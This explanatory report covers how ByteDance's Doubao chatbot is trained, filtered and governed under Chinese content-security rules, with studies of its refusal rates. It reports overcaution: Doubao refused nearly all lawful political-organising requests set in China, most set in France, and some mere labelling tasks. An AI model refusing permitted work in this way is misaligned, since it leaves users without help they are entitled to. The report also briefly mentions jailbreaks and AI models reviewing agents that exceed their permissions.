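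### No safety team in the credits

The Seed2.0 card lists hundreds of contributors alphabetically by first name, without teams or roles. The list includes senior managers, such as Yonghui Wu, Wenjia Zhu and Liang Xiang, as well as researchers. It also includes a Lin Yan, but again nothing links the name to the head of Alignment & Preparedness.

The names Xiaojun Xu, Hang Li and Chentao Cao do not appear in the contributor list, but ByteDance Seed notes that some contributors are listed under internal aliases. The missing names are therefore only weak evidence that Seed's safety researchers worked apart from the people who built its main model, though that is the simplest explanation. The list also doesn't show who, if anyone, tested the model for safety before its release.

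### Who checks the results?

Seed ran most of the comparisons in the Seed2.0 card itself. It took some care to be fair in the agent tests, where it used the higher of each competitor's official score and the score Seed obtained. Neither that card nor the evaluation section of the Seed1.8 card reports a safety test by an outside organisation. Seed promised in October 2026 to seek independent testing.

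Outside testers can learn a lot from a public model, including how often it refuses dangerous requests and how easily jailbreaks get past its refusals. Without special access or a fuller report from Seed, though, they can't easily find out what the model could do before ByteDance added its safeguards, or what Seed's staff found and fixed before release.

Seed already has tools that could help produce one. The Seed2.0 card describes an automated system in which language models review other models' answers, reasoning and actions and write up their weaknesses. In a customer-service test, it processed 278 cases for each of nine models in about 52 minutes. It found, among other things, that Seed2.0 Pro's poor attempts wasted turns on mechanical checks. Seed could use the same system to look for agents that exceed their permissions, but people would need to check the findings because the reviewing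 models also make mistakes.

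## Who decides what Doubao may say, and how is it enforced?

The Chinese government sets the limits on what Doubao may say, and ByteDance decides how to apply them. ByteDance has not publicly named a head of content security for the chatbot. Zhao Qi runs the product, and Zhu Wenjia's team in Seed trains its conversation model. 北京春田知韵科技有限公司 operates the service, so it is the company people sue.

### Content security as a legal duty

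ByteDance must do content security work to offer Doubao to the public in mainland China, but it can choose how much alignment research to do.

The main rules are China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other central regulators, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Services must "uphold the core socialist values" and must not generate content that may harm national security or that other laws forbid.

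A company must also register its service with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had done so by November 2025. ByteDance received approval and released its first public chatbot in August 2023, according to *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026), a study of the filters in five Chinese chatbots. The same study notes that in July the authorities had reportedly ordered several smaller AI sites to close because they hadn't met the legal requirements.

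Older rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-made or AI-altered media) require companies to label AI-generated content and to file their algorithms and their plans for monitoring and emergencies with the regulator. Labelling is lighter than the other duties because it identifies where a picture or video came from without limiting what Doubao can make.

Agents came under separate guidance in May 2026. According to 郑, users must be able to know what an agent is deciding on its own and must have the final say, and the agent may not act beyond its authorisation. The guidance also calls for limits on agents' behaviour, detection of attacks and control of permissions. These requirements are much closer to alignment than the content rules are, and they overlap with the work of Yan Lin's department.

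### The figures in the national standard

The interim measures are broad. The details are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the registration and testing of public AI services. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and several other competitors of ByteDance helped draft it, but ByteDance isn't listed as a drafter under its own name.

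| What the provider checks | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Reject it if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Training data after filtering | At least 96% acceptable when people check it, and 98% when software does |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly |
| Test questions | At least 2,000, updated monthly |
| The model's answers | At least 90% acceptable |
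| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, of which it refuses 95% or more |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, of which it refuses 5% or fewer |

The 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass rate are in the main text. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods for assessors.

An acceptable answer avoids 31 listed risks. Some would be on any safety team's list, such as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health. Others concern the state, such as subversion, separatism and "harming the national image", and some are commercial, such as disclosing trade secrets. The list has no separate category for help with biological or chemical weapons, a priority for Yan's department. A model could therefore do well on this test and still be dangerous in the ways that preparedness researchers worry about.

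A chatbot that refused everything political would fail the requirement in the last row of the table, because the questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

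### One question, from training to complaint

Suppose a user asks Doubao, in Chinese, what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, when the army violently ended pro-democracy protests in Beijing.

ByteDance could have reduced the model's knowledge of the event before training began. The standard requires companies to filter all training data with methods such as keywords, classifiers and human spot checks. Much Chinese text has also already passed through state censorship. A model trained on what remains may be less likely to express the views that censors removed, which Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call "censorship bias" in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*. Still, no company can filter so much text completely, so the model will probably know something about 1989.

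Next, ByteDance can teach the model to refuse during training. Under the standard, companies should make safety one of the main measures of a model's quality. The standard also suggests training the model on examples that people have labelled for safety, and at least one reviewer must approve each label. The 90% pass rate applies to the model's raw answers, before any filtering. A compliant model may therefore fail one test question in ten, which is one reason companies add filters.

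The input filter checks the question before the model answers. The standard requires some form of this, and Ablove and colleagues observed it in Doubao in March 2025 by reading the traffic between the chatbot and the browser, which showed where each block occurred. Doubao blocked the Tiananmen question at the input stage when it was asked in Chinese, as did DeepSeek, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. The user gets the message "Sorry, I can't answer your question" and a pop-up suggesting a new subject. The same four services blocked a question about the meaning of "May 35th", code for 4 June, the date of the crackdown. New codes like this are presumably why the standard calls for keyword lists to be updated every week.

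If a question passes the input filter, an output filter can still interrupt the answer. Ablove and colleagues saw Doubao write most of a reply, stop abruptly and add its standard apology. Most of Doubao's blocks, about 89%, came at the input stage. Doubao also attaches a hidden risk number from 0 to 13 to its exchanges, and every blocked exchange carried a 1, 5, 6 or 13. ByteDance therefore seems to sort conversations by the type or level of risk.

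It is harder to establish whether employees read users' chats. The standard requires enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and their duties include following national policy and analysing complaints, but it doesn't require them to read individual chats. In June 2026, Doubao users began asking whether employees read theirs, after an account was banned because its owner had sent an intimate photo. Citing public information, the Sina account 新浪乐迷公社 posted that software makes the first check and people review high-risk content. That is plausible, and the standard does direct companies to suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. But the post is a weak source, and it doesn't establish how many reviewers ByteDance employs.

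Finally, users can complain. The standard requires each company to provide a channel for complaints, such as a phone line or email address, and to set its own time limit for handling them. A complaint could get a harmful answer corrected, but it is unlikely to get Doubao to answer the Tiananmen question.

Most of what is known about this process comes from the rules or from outside researchers. ByteDance has been more open about other limits on Doubao. Before the 2026 college entrance exam, it said it would switch off the features that solve exam questions, DoNews reported. In August it denied that hotels could pay for a recommendation. Liu Xing, Doubao's head of public affairs, said merchants pay a fee only when a customer completes an order and can't buy a higher ranking, 第一财经 reported.

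### How often does Doubao refuse?

The two studies that measured Doubao most carefully seem to conflict. It was the most permissive of five chatbots in one and the strictest of ten models in the other.

Ablove and colleagues wrote 80 sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese censorship. They asked each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran each of the resulting 240 queries five times. Doubao's filters blocked 14 of the queries at least once, compared with 62 for Qwen, 88 for DeepSeek, 117 for Kimi and 186 for Baidu's chatbot.

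*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for help instead of factual questions. In a typical prompt, an ordinary citizen wanted to organise a peaceful, lawful strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan over a new minimum-wage policy. Other versions set the strike in Lyon and Marseille, or in two invented towns. Half the prompts supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Half asked for help organising other people, and the rest asked only for help researching and writing up the user's own view. The study used 72 prompts for each type of place.

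| Model | Refused, set in China | Refused, set in a foreign democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi | 84.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen | 70.8% | 12.5% |
| Four American models, average | 22.9% | 0% |

Doubao refused all but one of the 72 requests set in China. All four Chinese models were much stricter about China, but Doubao was also unusually strict about everywhere else. More often than not, it would have refused to help a user with a lawful campaign in France. It's hard to see how Chinese law requires this. ByteDance may have decided that refusing too much is safer than occasionally helping with the wrong campaign, or the model may have learned in training to avoid political organising in general.

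Whether the four Chinese models refused a request depended more on what the user wanted to do than on which side the user took. They refused about 54% of requests to organise people in support of a government policy, and about 42% of requests to express opposition to one without organising anyone. Liu and colleagues connect this to earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but acted quickly against anything that could bring people together. The models' refusals follow a similar pattern, but they also refuse much of the criticism that the censors would have allowed.

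In a follow-up test, the researchers asked the models only to label how much organising each request involved. The other three Chinese models always did so, but Doubao refused 62 times out of 432, always on requests about organising political activity in China.

The two studies can both be right. Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks by filters outside the model, deliberately excluding the model's own refusals, while Liu and colleagues counted any refusal. Doubao could therefore have few external blocks and many refusals if ByteDance relies mainly on training. The tests were also about 18 months apart, and asking for a fact is different from asking for help with a strike.

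The refusal rates above are for English prompts, with the model's reasoning mode off, so they don't show exactly what Doubao's mostly Chinese users experience. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and those about foreign countries shrank by 42 percentage points. But the four models deflected in 23% of their political answers, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English.

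Zhang (2025), in *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, compared Doubao's answers to sensitive questions with those of ChatGPT and Claude. Doubao answered none of four questions about Tiananmen. It introduced Xi Jinping in positive terms, emphasising diplomacy, but refused to explain why he was consolidating so much power. Asked why the Communist Party suppresses dissent, it treated the question as misinformation and responded that the Party welcomes feedback through official channels. ChatGPT and Claude answered all of these questions. The comparison was small and qualitative, so it doesn't show how common this behaviour is in Doubao.

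The best-known figures on Chinese models come from *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, in which Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to nine models, not including Doubao. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of the time and the Western ones at most 3%.

### Protection or censorship?

On 2 September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration reported on the second stage of a campaign to clean up AI applications. Local regulators had pressed Doubao and three rivals, Yuanbao, Qianwen and Wenxin Yiyan, to inspect themselves and get better at recognising and blocking material harmful to minors, according to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026). Regulators had removed more than 5.61 million illegal or rule-breaking items nationwide since the campaign began, but this total doesn't show how many came from Doubao.

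Doubao and Qianwen had already withdrawn their agent functions that year. Both planned to do so on 15 July, and users complained that the companies were being indiscriminate, according to headlines from 第一财经. The two competitors may have chosen the same date because of outside pressure, but this is a guess based on the timing.

Regulators present the rules as protection. The national standard says generative AI has created many new risks and needs a safety baseline, and the September notice was about children. Critics call the same system censorship. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that Chinese chatbots, tested with more than 100 prompts on around 30 topics, gave almost the same refusals and official lines in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The answers the paper quotes on one public health controversy are DeepSeek's, so it is better evidence about Chinese chatbots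 in general than about Doubao.

Each description is accurate for part of the list of 31 risks. Keeping sexual material away from children protects users, while refusing to say what happened in 1989 or to help with a lawful petition protects the government. The same filters and training methods can do both, so it is difficult for outsiders to judge ByteDance's content security by the number of items it blocks. ByteDance doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the refusal studies.

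The rules are weaker on ordinary mistakes. Under the standard, companies should reduce errors, but inaccuracy counts among its 31 risks only for sensitive services, such as medical or financial information. In May 2026 a man lost 600 yuan by cancelling a flight after Doubao told him the fee would be 5%. Doubao promised to compensate him but didn't pay, according to DoNews, so he sued its operator with a complaint that Doubao had written for him. Doubao had also told him he could win the case on his own, an exchange that became a popular meme, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Hallucinates Flight Refund, Sparking Memes in China*.

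The interim measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they presumably don't apply to Dola, the overseas version. Dola may still refuse some of the same questions. ByteDance could use the same trained model in both products, and refusals learned in training would then carry over even if it removed the Chinese filters. None of these studies tested Dola.

### Who answers for Doubao's content?

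The legal duties fall on the company that provides the service, not on a named executive. The standard requires providers to put a specific person in charge of intellectual property, but has no equivalent requirement for political or harmful content.

ByteDance also has an editor-in-chief, a post Zhang Fuping has held. It is unclear whether Zhang still holds it, or whether the role covers chatbot answers as well as the company's news and video platforms.

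Zhao Qi is the most senior person clearly responsible for the product. Zhao moved to Doubao in September 2025 after working on user growth, advertising and recruitment for ByteDance's AI businesses. Zhao then broke up Doubao's independent evaluation team and spread its members across the business groups, according to DoNews, which cites LatePost. In September 2026 Zhao was also cutting about half of a roughly 50-person team that worked on the strategy and evaluation of Doubao's conversations. It is unclear from the report whether either team checked content security. If they did, some of the people judging Doubao's answers now work for the groups that produce them.

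Zhu Wenjia's team has more direct influence over what the model refuses. It adapts Seed's foundation models into the smaller ones that Doubao uses, and around June 2026 it merged several of these into one. The team has since been shrinking, and the merged model's lead changed twice within a month.

It is less clear who is responsible for the filters. Li Hang, then director of AI Lab, listed content security as part of ByteDance's responsible AI work in *Bytedance's Responsible AI*, alongside data security and privacy. Yan's department later absorbed the Responsible AI team, but its published descriptions don't mention content security by name. Wang Yinglei managed content rules at TikTok and would be a natural choice to oversee Doubao's filters, but ByteDance hasn't said that Wang does.
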